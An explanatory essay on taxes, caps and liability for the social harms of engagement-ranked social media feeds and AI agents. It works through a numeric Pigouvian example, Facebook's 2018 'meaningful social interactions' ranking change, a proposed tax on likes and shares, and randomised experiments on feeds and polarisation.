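# Taxes, liability and quotas for the social harms of engagement-maximising and agentic AI

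## What an unpriced harm is, and how a tax, a cap or liability would price it

Social media companies decide what each user sees with recommender systems, programs that select and order posts. Many of these systems rank posts for engagement (clicks, likes, shares, replies, time spent) because advertisers pay for attention. Some of the resulting harm falls on people who are not part of these transactions. If a feed makes voters more hostile to one another, the resulting politics harms everyone who lives under it, including people who have never opened the app. AI agents, which act on their own by browsing, buying, writing code or sending messages, can also burden people who never chose to use them. If an agent sends out a thousand job applications for its owner, other people have to spend time reading them.

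Economists have studied unpriced harms for about a century, mostly those from smoke, traffic and alcohol. Their standard remedies are to tax the activity, cap its quantity, or let injured people claim compensation. Nobody has settled whether any of these would work for a harm as spread out as political polarisation.

### Costs to others and costs to oneself

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, and that the parties neither pay for nor get paid for. An internality is a cost that people impose on their own later selves, for example through weak self-control. Suppose a student opens a video feed at ten, means to stop at half past, and is still watching at midnight. Her tiredness the next day is an internality. If her roommate, who does not use the app, cannot follow the conversation at breakfast and feels left out, that is an externality.

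*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) measured the roommate's side of this among more than 1,000 US college students. Students were asked how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks, knowing that they might be given a real offer at a random price if it was one their answer implied they would accept. The average user wanted $55 if everyone else kept using the app. When asked about switching TikTok off for all participating students on campus, the same users would pay $24 on average to make it happen. Including nonusers raises that average to $43, and 83% of nonusers would pay something. Without an externality, it is hard to explain why people who get nothing from a product would pay to be rid of it.

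The sign of that result seems more reliable than its size. For Instagram, the corresponding amounts were only $6 and $9. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on their campus having the app, but only 33% of users said they would prefer a world without it. College students are also probably unusually sensitive to what their classmates do.

Evidence on the student's own side comes from a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, described in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). Some participants were given a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Nobody had to use it, yet 89% did, and their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks, which makes little sense for someone who can stop whenever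 they want. Combining these results with those of a second treatment, which paid people to cut down, the economists estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use and cost Americans about $20.3 billion a year. That figure depends on a model and on volunteers who answered Facebook advertisements before short video had spread across the platforms. It is also smaller than the benefit people get from the platforms, since the estimates the economists cite for the value of a single platform to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

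The two kinds of harm need different remedies. The student can deal with an internality herself if she has a good enough tool, since she both causes the harm and suffers it. A setting on her phone helps her roommate only if it happens to get the student off the app. Allcott and colleagues point out that one person's overuse makes it harder for others to stay away, so the two harms can also reinforce each other.

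### Why the harm stays out of the ranking

Designers build a recommender system to maximise a quantity called its ranking objective, which normally omits harm to outsiders. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to expect the system to increase that harm rather than leave it roughly unchanged.

Their model describes the world by a list of attributes that people value. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designer gives the machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The two computer scientists prove that if the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, put the freed resources into an attribute that does count, and score higher, so the optimisation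 would not yet have settled.

One example is a content feed whose four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. User attention and screen space are finite. The designers include only the first two attributes in the objective, because revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises this objective, total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls, while the measured score keeps rising.

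This argument depends heavily on the assumption that everything competes for the same resources. If well-being rose along with engagement, a system that maximised engagement would improve well-being by accident. Real feeds also never reach the mathematical limit. The argument still supports a more modest claim, that an optimiser will sacrifice any amount of something its objective leaves out for a small gain in something the objective includes.

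A tax affects software indirectly, by changing how much a company earns from each setting. This gives the company's managers and engineers a reason to change the setting.

### Pigou's remedy, with numbers

The idea of charging for such harms goes back to the English economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, he described the case where one person sells a service to another and in doing so injures third parties, who have no way to enforce compensation. His examples include factory smoke and rabbits that overrun a farm because the neighbour keeps land for shooting. A better contract between buyer and seller cannot help, because the injured people are not parties to it, but the state can discourage the activity, most obviously with a tax. Pigou also thought that towns needed an authority with power to cap the amount of building in a given area.

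A Pigouvian tax is a tax on each unit of an activity, set equal to the marginal damage. Marginal damage is the harm one more unit does to others.

Suppose a platform's ranking formula contains a weight, *w*, which sets how strongly the feed favours posts that provoke a reaction. In this example, with invented numbers, the platform's profit in millions of dollars is 10*w* − 0.5*w*², and the harm to outsiders is 4*w*. Profit rises with *w* at first because provocative posts hold attention, but falls at higher weights as users tire of them.

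A small increase in *w* adds profit at the rate of 10 − *w*, which reaches zero at *w* = 10, so the platform, left alone, picks 10. It earns 50 and does harm of 40, which leaves society a net gain of 10. The best choice for society maximises profit minus harm, 6*w* − 0.5*w*², which peaks at *w* = 6. Profit is then 42, harm 24 and the net gain 18. Coming down from 10 to 6 costs the platform 8, its abatement cost, and spares everyone else 16. Going from 6 to 5 would cost the platform another 4.5 and spare others only 4. The best amount of harm for society in this example is therefore 24, not zero.

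With a tax of 4 on each unit of *w*, the platform's profit becomes 10*w* − 0.5*w*² − 4*w*. This is the same as society's sum, so the platform maximises its profit by choosing 6. A legal cap of 6 leads to the same choice, because the platform would otherwise choose a higher *w*.

Liability makes a firm pay after the harm, when a court orders it to compensate the people it injured. Davis (2026), in *To Fix Social Media, Make Companies Pay the Price of Compulsive Use*, calls it a form of "ex post regulation". A platform that expected to pay damages of 4 for every unit of *w* would also choose 6, if the victims could sue and win.

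| $ million | *w* | Platform keeps | Government receives | Victims lose, after compensation | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Tax of 4 per unit | 6 | 18 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| Cap at 6 | 6 | 42 | 0 | 24 | 18 |
| Full liability | 6 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

All three remedies produce the same feed and the same net gain, but they differ in who pays. Compared with no rule, the cap costs the platform 8 and the tax costs it 32, so a company that expects either has good reason to lobby for the cap. The victims do no better under the tax than under the cap unless the government spends the revenue on them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that the government need not do so unless the statute reserves the revenue for them. The platform may also shift part of the bill to its customers, the advertisers, by charging them more.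 Economists call the shifted share the pass-through. The tax and the cap produce the same feed here only because the regulator knows both formulas, which no real regulator does.

*Platform-Driven Hate Speech* (Solferino, 2026) uses a model with a similar structure. A monopoly platform chooses how strongly to amplify hateful posts, bears a cost that grows with the square of the amplification, and pays a tax on each unit of it. Revenue is nonlinear in amplification because hate spreads from person to person like an infection, so more amplification also creates more spreaders, whose posts bring in more revenue. In the model, the tax lowers the prevalence of hate speech and the harm to victims. It differs from Pigou's tax because the government counts tax revenue as a benefit and ignores the platform's profit, which gives it a reason to tax even where there is no harm to correct.

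### Coase's objection, and why it fails for crowds

Forty years after Pigou's book, the economist Ronald Coase attacked the whole approach. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argues that stopping A from harming B also harms A, so the question is which of the two harms to allow, rather than how to stop A. The same applies to feeds, since about four in ten users in the TikTok experiment put no negative value on their campus having the app, and a rule that shrank it would take something from them.

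Coase then argued that A and B could often settle the matter themselves, and gave the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbour's crops. Suppose a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is legally liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without it, and he gives up that money by keeping the steer. Either way, he keeps it only if it brings in more than its other costs plus $3. The herd is therefore the same size under both rules, although who pays whom differs.

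Bargaining can also work without a tax in the ranking example. Moving from *w* = 10 to *w* = 6 is worth 16 to the victims and costs the platform 8, so any payment between 8 and 16 leaves both sides better off. If the victims instead have a legal right to forbid the ranking altogether, the platform will buy their permission to go up to *w* = 6, which is worth 42 to it and costs them 24. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* gives another reason to favour such bargains, which is that the two parties often know more about the damage than the government does.

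Later economists named this result the Coase theorem. *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?* (2024), a history of the theorem, stresses that it holds only under restrictive assumptions, above all that transacting is costless. Coase called that assumption "very unrealistic". He noted that a real bargain requires finding the other party, telling them what one wants, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that they keep to it.

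Suppose that 40 million people share the harm from the platform equally. The move from 10 to 6 is then worth 40 cents to each of them, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer or even reading the contract. Each would also benefit from the calmer feed, or the calmer politics, without contributing, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Giving the legal right to the people harmed instead would not help much, because the platform would then need 40 million signatures, and any one person could hold out for a larger share. People harmed by polarisation also may not know that they have been harmed, or by which company.

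Bargaining can fail even between two people. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *An experimental study of the effect of private information*, had people bargain in pairs. Outcomes were significantly less efficient when the bargainers had private information than when both knew everything, and many negotiations broke down. Neighbours' knowledge of their own situation helps them bargain, but platforms know far more about their rankings than outsiders do, which makes bargaining harder.

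Coase thought that government regulation might well do better than the market where smoke affects "a vast number of people". He added that regulation might also cost more than it is worth, in which case the right policy is to do nothing. In the ranking example, the tax raises society's net gain from $10 million to $18 million, so the country is better off without the tax if running it costs more than $8 million.

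### What a correct tax needs

If the parties cannot bargain, somebody else has to set the price. A tax can set it correctly only if there is a measurable base to tax, an estimate of the marginal damage, and no untaxed way to do the same harm.

The tax base is the quantity on which the government charges the tax. In the example it is *w*, which is set inside the company's software, where tax inspectors can't easily check it. Governments therefore tax a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the harm, but a badly chosen proxy can leave the harm unchanged. Suppose the government taxes the platform's profit at 48%. The platform still does best at *w* = 10, because 52% of the largest profit is more than 52% of any smaller one. The tax raises $24 million, the same as the correct tax, but the harm stays at 40. Tech Policy Press' *To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification* criticises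 taxes on advertising revenue for a similar reason, since a platform that amplifies more harmful material owes no extra tax if its advertising revenue stays flat.

The tax rate has to match the marginal damage roughly, but in this example a moderate error still leaves the tax much better than none. If officials think the damage per unit is 2 when it is really 4, and set the tax at 2, the platform picks *w* = 8 and the net gain is 16, compared with 10 without a tax. A tax of 6 also gives 16. But a tax of 8, twice the correct rate, pushes *w* down to 2 and the net gain back to 10, the same as with no tax.

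Real estimates could easily be off by more than that. The campus experiment measured the value of removing an app completely, whereas setting a tax requires knowing the effect of slightly more or less use. Bursztyn and colleagues add that each user makes the app more valuable to other users and life worse for nonusers, so a tax that reduces use hurts users and helps nonusers. They think some positive tax would have raised well-being among their students, but that designing an actual tax would require a far more detailed analysis of the general population. The harm they studied is also easy to ask about, because a student can say what it would be worth to have TikTok gone from campus for a month, whereas it is much less clear what anyone would answer if asked to price slightly less hatred between their neighbours.

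A platform may also avoid a tax by replacing one harmful feature with another. Suppose the platform in the example has a second dial, *v*, which sets how many alarming notifications it sends and affects profit and harm exactly as *w* does. A tax of 4 on *w* alone now leads the platform to set *w* to 0 and *v* to 10. It pays no tax, still earns 50 and still does 40 of harm. Real substitutes are less perfect, but companies have many dials. Davis expects companies to respond to outright bans on particular design features by inventing new ones that are just as harmful but fall outside the wording. Faivre and Cen warn that taxed firms may restructure their activities or move them abroad. If users were taxed instead, a platform might pay them enough to cancel the tax. Bursztyn and colleagues raise as an open question whether the law would allow this.

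## A tax on likes and shares: Facebook's 2018 ranking change and a model of it

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that prompted comments, reactions and shares, a change much like raising *w* on the invented platform. Three economists have since modelled how strongly a platform favours such posts and proposed a tax on likes and shares that would give a company a reason to favour them less.

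### What Facebook changed

During 2017 Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation that draws on internal documents, reports that the company feared people would eventually stop using the site. In public the company gave a different reason for its 2018 ranking change. Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that the company wanted people to connect more and to consume less media in isolation.

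Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021) gives the points from an internal note of December 2017. A like earned a post 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare with no added text earned 5, and a comment or reshare of some substance earned 30. The company could multiply the points by 0.5 if the poster and the person responding were connected only by a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

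To choose these numbers, Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments, in which people received extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts those people would write. Neither method measured any effect on people outside the exchange.

The 2018 change built on the existing ranking. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that it was no "sea change", because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. According to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reaction emojis had counted five times as much as likes since 2017.

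In Facebook's own tests, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Complaints soon followed. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. Facebook's researchers also noted in memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". The parties had an interest in their own reach, and none of this evidence measures the effect on voters, but it does suggest that politicians changed what they posted to suit the ranking.

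Some Facebook employees tried to reverse part of the change. One component, "downstream MSI", promoted a post if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In spring 2020, Facebook weakened this component for posts about politics and health, after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. When staff proposed going further, Mark Zuckerberg was open to a test. But according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, he would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company would therefore accept a cut in harm only if it lost almost no engagement, a calculation that a tax is supposed to change.

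### How extreme posts reach everyone

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models a platform that ranks news posts about a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Every user's view and every post has a position on a line. In the main version, users' views and posts both follow a bell curve centred on the truth, so most are roughly right and a few are far off on either side.

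Users arrive one at a time, and each clicks on one post. Before clicking, they can see which side a post leans toward, but not how far. Most prefer their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on posts near the top.

After clicking, a user sees the post's exact position and may "highlight" it, the model's term for liking, sharing or otherwise endorsing a post. The model assumes that users highlight only posts close to their own view, and that people with extreme views highlight more. In the simplest version of the formula, the probability that a user is the kind who highlights is 1 − exp(−*z*²/2), where *z* is the distance of the user's view from the centre in standard deviations. This probability is zero at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

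The platform then updates its ranking. Each click adds 1 to a post's popularity, and each highlight adds a further η (eta), a weight the platform chooses. Suppose two posts on the same side, one mild and one extreme, each have 100 clicks, but the mild post has 5 highlights and the extreme one has 20. If η is 0, they tie at 100. If η is 1, the extreme post leads by 120 to 105, and if η is 100, it leads by 2,100 to 600. When the extreme post moves to the top, more people click on it, including moderates who could see only which side it was on before clicking. Some of these new readers also highlight it.

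In the economists' approximation, clicks on posts at position *y* are proportional to (1 + η·μ(*y*))·*f*(*y*), where *f*(*y*) is the density of posts at that position and μ(*y*) is the number of highlights those posts attract per click. When η is 0, clicks follow *f*(*y*), the bell curve around the truth. When η is large, the μ(*y*) term dominates, and clicks form two humps, one on each side of the truth.

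Raising η from 0 to 100 in the simulation increases the polarisation index (the gap between the posts that the two sides click on) from 1.8 to 2.8, and the misinformation index (the average distance between the truth and the posts people click on) from 2.4 to 3.6. Both indices describe what people read. The model does not include changes in their beliefs or hostility between the sides. It also holds the supply of posts fixed, so it leaves out the way parties turned negative to suit the ranking. Including that would presumably make the results worse.

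*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title using a similar model whose parameters come from experiments with people.

In this model, the externality comes from the weight η. A user who likes an extreme post affects other users only when η is positive, because the like then changes what everyone sees.

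### Taxing the highlight

The platform in the model wants engagement, ENG, which is the total number of clicks and highlights. Since engagement keeps rising with η, an untaxed platform sets η as high as it can. Now let the government charge the platform τ (tau) for every highlight, and let H be the number of highlights. The platform maximises

ENG(η) − τ·H(η)

At its best choice, a small increase in η must add as much engagement as it adds tax:

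dENG/dη = τ·dH/dη

Germano and colleagues conclude that a higher tax (τ) makes it more expensive for the platform to increase the weight its ranking gives to likes and shares (η), so the platform picks a lower weight, and both misinformation and polarisation fall.

Their definitions imply a less gradual effect, which they do not point out. Each user clicks exactly once, so the number of clicks is fixed at the number of users, *N*, and engagement is *N* + H. After tax, the platform is left with *N* + (1 − τ)·H. If τ is below 1, every highlight still earns something and the platform sets η as high as it did before the tax, but if τ is above 1, every highlight loses money and the platform sets η to 0. A tax that took half the value of each highlight would therefore raise revenue without changing the feed.

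A smoother response needs an extra assumption, such as each additional highlight earning the platform a little less than the one before. The platform would then raise η only until one more highlight earned τ, so a higher tax would lower the weight. The economists mention that advertisers may dislike appearing beside misinformation, which might limit η, but they leave this out of the model.

The switch also undermines one of the proposal's attractions, which is that it doesn't require a ban on highlights. In the model, a tax high enough to change the ranking makes every like a loss to the company, which could respond by removing the button. The tax would fall just as heavily on a platform that gave likes no weight in its ranking, although according to the economists likes do no harm there. The tax uses likes as a proxy for their weight in the ranking, but a company can change either without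 changing the other in proportion.

The economists have good reason to use a proxy, because a tax on misinformation or polarisation itself would require somebody to classify posts in real time, which they consider technically and politically difficult. Likes and shares are easy to count, and an auditor can check the count. The government also wouldn't need to see the ranking software or tell the company how to write it.

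They suggest taxing only political or health posts, or charging more for the kinds of engagement that extreme users favour most. They also suggest that governments could limit advertising on posts that spread very widely. But a tax on only political posts would again require classifying content, even if it is easier to decide that a post is political than that it is false. One reason given in an internal Facebook proposal to remove downstream MSI from all posts was that the company's classifier missed much civic content in many at-risk countries. A tax authority that relied on such a classifier would miss the same posts, and the company would have little reason to improve the classifier.

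Germano and colleagues do not calculate what the tax should be. That would require putting a price on polarisation, and their index has no unit that anyone could convert into money.

### Evidence from Italy and the United States

To test the model, the economists treat Facebook's 2018 change as an increase in η. They check whether, after the change, people exposed to it had moved further towards extremes than people who were not. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

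For Italy, the study uses Ipsos opinion polls from June 2017 to June 2018. The polls did not ask about Facebook, so the study compares people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. About 60% of Italians used Facebook at the time. For the United States, the study uses six Pew Research Center surveys conducted between January 2016 and July 2019, and compares Facebook users with users of other social media.

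The Italian data also allow an indirect measure of affective polarisation, meaning dislike and distrust of people because they support the other political side. The measure uses how likely each respondent thought they were to vote for each party, and rises as those likelihoods spread apart.

| Survey | Outcome | Before the change | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 26,558 responses | Places self on the left or right, not near the centre | 36% | +4.6 points | 1.3 to 7.9 |
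| Italy, 14,837 responses | Affective polarisation index | 1.21 | +0.067 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| US, 11,234 responses | "Very liberal" or "very conservative" | 19% | +7.2 points | 0.6 to 13.9 |

The first Italian effect is about a tenth of a standard deviation. The paper's text gives the effect on affective polarisation as 0.9 of a standard deviation, but its figures imply about 0.12, so the 0.9 looks like a mistake. These changes are small for one person, but a shift of four or five points across all Italians who follow politics online would involve many people.

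It is harder to say that Facebook's ranking caused these changes. In Italy, the two groups had moved in parallel before the update, which supports the method, and the effect became statistically significant from the third month after it. But Italy held a general election in March 2018, which is also an obvious reason for people to change how likely they think they are to vote for each party. The economists reran the analysis without January to March, and the effects became slightly larger. Excluding those months deals with a temporary surge during the campaign, but it would not remove a lasting difference in how the election affected people who followed it online.

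The American comparison identifies Facebook users directly but uses few surveys. Excluding the 2016 surveys leaves only one from before the change. The estimate stays at about 7 points, but its margin of error then includes zero. Facebook users also started out about 5 points less likely than the others to hold very liberal or very conservative views, so part of the rise may be Facebook users catching up.

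Even if Facebook's update was the cause, it also cut publishers' reach and gave more weight to interactions between people who knew each other, which the economists count as a form of personalisation. The surveys cannot separate these effects from that of a higher η. Germano and colleagues also acknowledge that randomised experiments on Facebook in 2020 found no significant change in political attitudes. They suggest that three months was too short, and that changing a small fraction of users' feeds misses what happens when everyone's feed changes. These explanations are plausible, but they are not evidence that the effect exists.

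### When the tax backfires or misses

The case for the tax depends heavily on who highlights posts. If moderates highlight as readily as extremists, posts near the centre collect the most highlights, because more people are near the centre, and a higher η ranks those posts higher. In the economists' simulation of this case, raising η from 0 to 100 lowers the polarisation index from 1.8 to 1.3 and the misinformation index from 2.4 to 1.7.

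They think this describes "soft" news such as sport, entertainment and travel. They cite a 2015 study of more than 10 million American Facebook users, which found that shares of political and world news clustered at the two ideological ends, but shares of soft news did not. The economists conclude that soft news needs no tax. Their figures support the stronger conclusion that taxing likes on soft news would do harm, by weakening a signal that helps people find accurate posts. A single rate on all likes would therefore improve some of the feed and worsen some of it.

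Political news can also be an exception. If the truth lies far from the point where the public divides into two camps, the people who look extreme may be right. The economists show that a higher η can then reduce misinformation. A tax official can't easily tell which disputes are like this, especially while they are going on.

In an extended version of the model, the platform can also personalise rankings. Each side has its own ranking, and the platform chooses how far to discount clicks and highlights from the other side. A larger discount raises engagement and polarisation but barely affects misinformation, and the same is true for soft news. Germano and colleagues accept that a taxed platform might increase the discount to make up for a lower η, and that regulators might have to control both. In the model as written, though, personalisation raises engagement only by producing more highlights,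 all of which are taxable. A company could use personalisation to get around the tax if it also earned money from something the tax doesn't count.

The obvious substitute for likes and shares is watch time, which a tax on them would not cover. A video feed can learn what holds people's attention without anyone pressing a button. Facebook moved partly in this direction without a tax. Metz reports that by September 2018 it had chosen 11 countries where it would mix meaningful social interactions (MSI) with more video. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that ranking public content was a better way to increase visits than optimising for MSI. Such a tax would have strengthened the case for that shift.

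Such a shift would help in the model, which assumes that users can't see a post's exact position until they click, so clicks carry no information about how extreme it is. Watch time is different, because people decide whether to keep watching after seeing what a video contains. If people with extreme views watch extreme videos for longer, watch time would act as a highlight without anyone pressing a button, and would produce the same feedback. Even clicks may be less neutral than the model assumes. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative.

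A direct limit on η for political posts would avoid some of these problems. The company could keep the like button and the income from it, and would gain nothing by discouraging harmless likes. Facebook's cut to downstream MSI for civic and health posts was a voluntary rule of roughly this kind. So was its 2020 decision to stop counting the "angry" reaction. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* recounts that this decision came after Facebook's data scientists found that posts which drew the reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. A legal limit would still require a way to recognise political posts, and it would not affect watch time unless it covered that too. Regulators would also have to inspect the ranking software, and the tax was designed to avoid such inspections.

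## How much harm does ranking do? The feed experiments

A government setting the rate of a tax on likes and shares would need to know how much more hostile people become when a platform ranks their feed slightly more for engagement, and how much that hostility costs everybody else. Randomised experiments now give a rough answer to the first question, at least for the users themselves, but the second is much harder to answer.

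Most of these experiments use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a party's supporters, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between someone's ratings of the two sides is a common measure of affective polarisation. Researchers also report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers vary, so that studies that asked different questions can be roughly compared.

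### What engagement ranking selects

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Since people choose whom to follow, the difference between the two sets shows what the algorithm adds to their own choices.

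The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 SD. Yet users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. When the researchers built a third timeline from the tweets users said they valued most, its tweets expressed less anger and hostility, though more of them may have agreed with the user.

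These results suggest that a platform could remove some of the hostility by ranking for what people say they want, and that many users would not miss the hostility. They don't measure lasting harm, because users reported their feelings straight after reading each tweet. Effects were much smaller in experiments that measured them later.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what people saw on X without the company's help, by having participants install a browser extension that intercepted their feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility, such as animosity towards the other party's supporters or support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it showed at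 least four.

The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down one group's feeds and added extra ones, from the user's own side, to another's. Each group had its own control group. People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their controls at the end, with a 95% range of 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs, with a range of 0.17 to 4.79.

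Both ranges only just exclude zero. The participants also saw an unusual amount of political content. The researchers recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and the average was 32%, so a typical user would presumably change less.

A tax rate depends on the effect of slightly more or slightly less exposure, and the two halves of the experiment gave different estimates of that effect. The first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its controls, while the second saw only 23% more. At face value, a given change in exposure therefore had more than four times as much effect in the second group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, a tax rate based on the benefit of removing hostile posts would be far too low to deter a platform from adding them.

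A larger experiment followed during the 2024 US election campaign. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings for six months on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. The first ranking moved constructive posts up, and the second also moved toxic posts down. The third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the parties, and the fourth replaced them with ones that a language model rated as likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from 95 outlets.

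Averaged over all five rankings, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and the thermometer gap shrank by 1.5 degrees. The estimates for all five had the same sign. Two were statistically significant on their own: the ranking that moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD).

This evidence isn't overwhelming. The team tested ten main outcomes, and if those were independent, rankings with no effect would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5% level. The similar earlier result on X makes this one more believable. But support for partisan violence and empathy for the other side didn't change measurably, and a government trying to price the harm would care about both.

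### Switching the algorithm off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole algorithm rather than one kind of post. In the summer of 2023, the economists randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the users who joined the study had been on the chronological feed, so the economists could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

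Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect how polarised people's feelings towards the parties were (affective polarisation), but switching it on moved political opinions to the right. It made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching it off did not move opinions back. While the algorithm was on, people had started following conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

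A tax on engagement ranking might therefore prevent new harm without undoing existing harm, like a tax on a pollutant that stays in a lake for years. Officials also could not put a price on the shift to the right without taking sides, because some citizens regard it as damage and others as an improvement. Hostility between the parties is a more promising target, since a government could tax it without favouring either one.

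The best-known evidence that feeds matter little comes from experiments that Meta ran with outside academics around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. The study covered 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023) and found no significant change in affective polarisation. Related experiments that hid reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources did not reduce polarisation either. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks also did not reduce it.

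Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the control group in the chronological experiment did not have Facebook's normal algorithm. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate Meta dataset, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment. If they are right, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that limited misinformation more than usual.

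The objection is good, but it matters more for misinformation than for polarisation, which Bagchi and colleagues did not measure. The drop they found also began on election day, almost halfway through the experiment.

A simpler explanation for the null result is that a chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects could cancel out. On Facebook, it showed people more untrustworthy content, but also more posts from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts, which probably explains why they could find an effect in a week.

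### Leaving Facebook, and the case that social media matters little

Another way to measure a platform's effect is to pay people to leave it. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered about a quarter of the users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote, and the rest $25 to do so for one week.

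Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.030 SD among those who left Instagram. Because the team was testing many outcomes, it had committed to a stricter significance threshold than usual. Neither result met that threshold, so the team reported no significant effect.

These estimates are almost the same as the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues present as evidence that better ranking reduces polarisation, though the match is partly luck because the two indices use different questions. Researchers who say that feeds polarise people and researchers who find no effect seem to disagree more about what to call the effect than about its size. An effect of about 0.03 SD is also easy to miss. Only about 1,200 people in the X experiment had started on the chronological feed, too few to detect it reliably.

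Oddly, leaving Facebook altogether did no more than reranking a feed on a computer. One reason may be that people who left also gave up the calmer parts of the site, and spent about a quarter of the time they saved on other apps. An earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, also found a reduction that was not significant (0.06 SD), but it did find a significant reduction of 0.10 SD in polarisation over issues. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving one platform makes less difference in a presidential election because people hear so much about politics elsewhere.

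The case that social media is a minor cause of polarisation rests largely on the 2020 experiments. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* concludes from them that the algorithm may not be to blame. Long-run trends also support the case. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, or almost 0.9 SD by 2020. At that rate, more than half of the growth would have happened before Facebook existed. Leaving Facebook reversed about 3.5% of the total growth, or 7% at the upper end of the margin of error.

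This argument seems right about the direct effect of a feed on its user. It implies that a tax on ranking could not undo polarisation, but the tax might still be worthwhile. A factory that produces 3% of a town's smoke should still cut its share if doing so costs less than the damage it prevents. But the smaller the harm from ranking, the more likely it is that the cost of running the tax would exceed the benefit.

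### What a comparison between users leaves out

All of these experiments compare people in the same country at the same time, so they can't detect anything that affects both groups equally. Suppose engagement ranking has made political parties nastier, as Polish and Spanish parties told Facebook it had. Someone who deactivates Facebook still hears the nastier politicians on television, as does everyone in the control group, so the experiment would show no effect from this, however large the harm.

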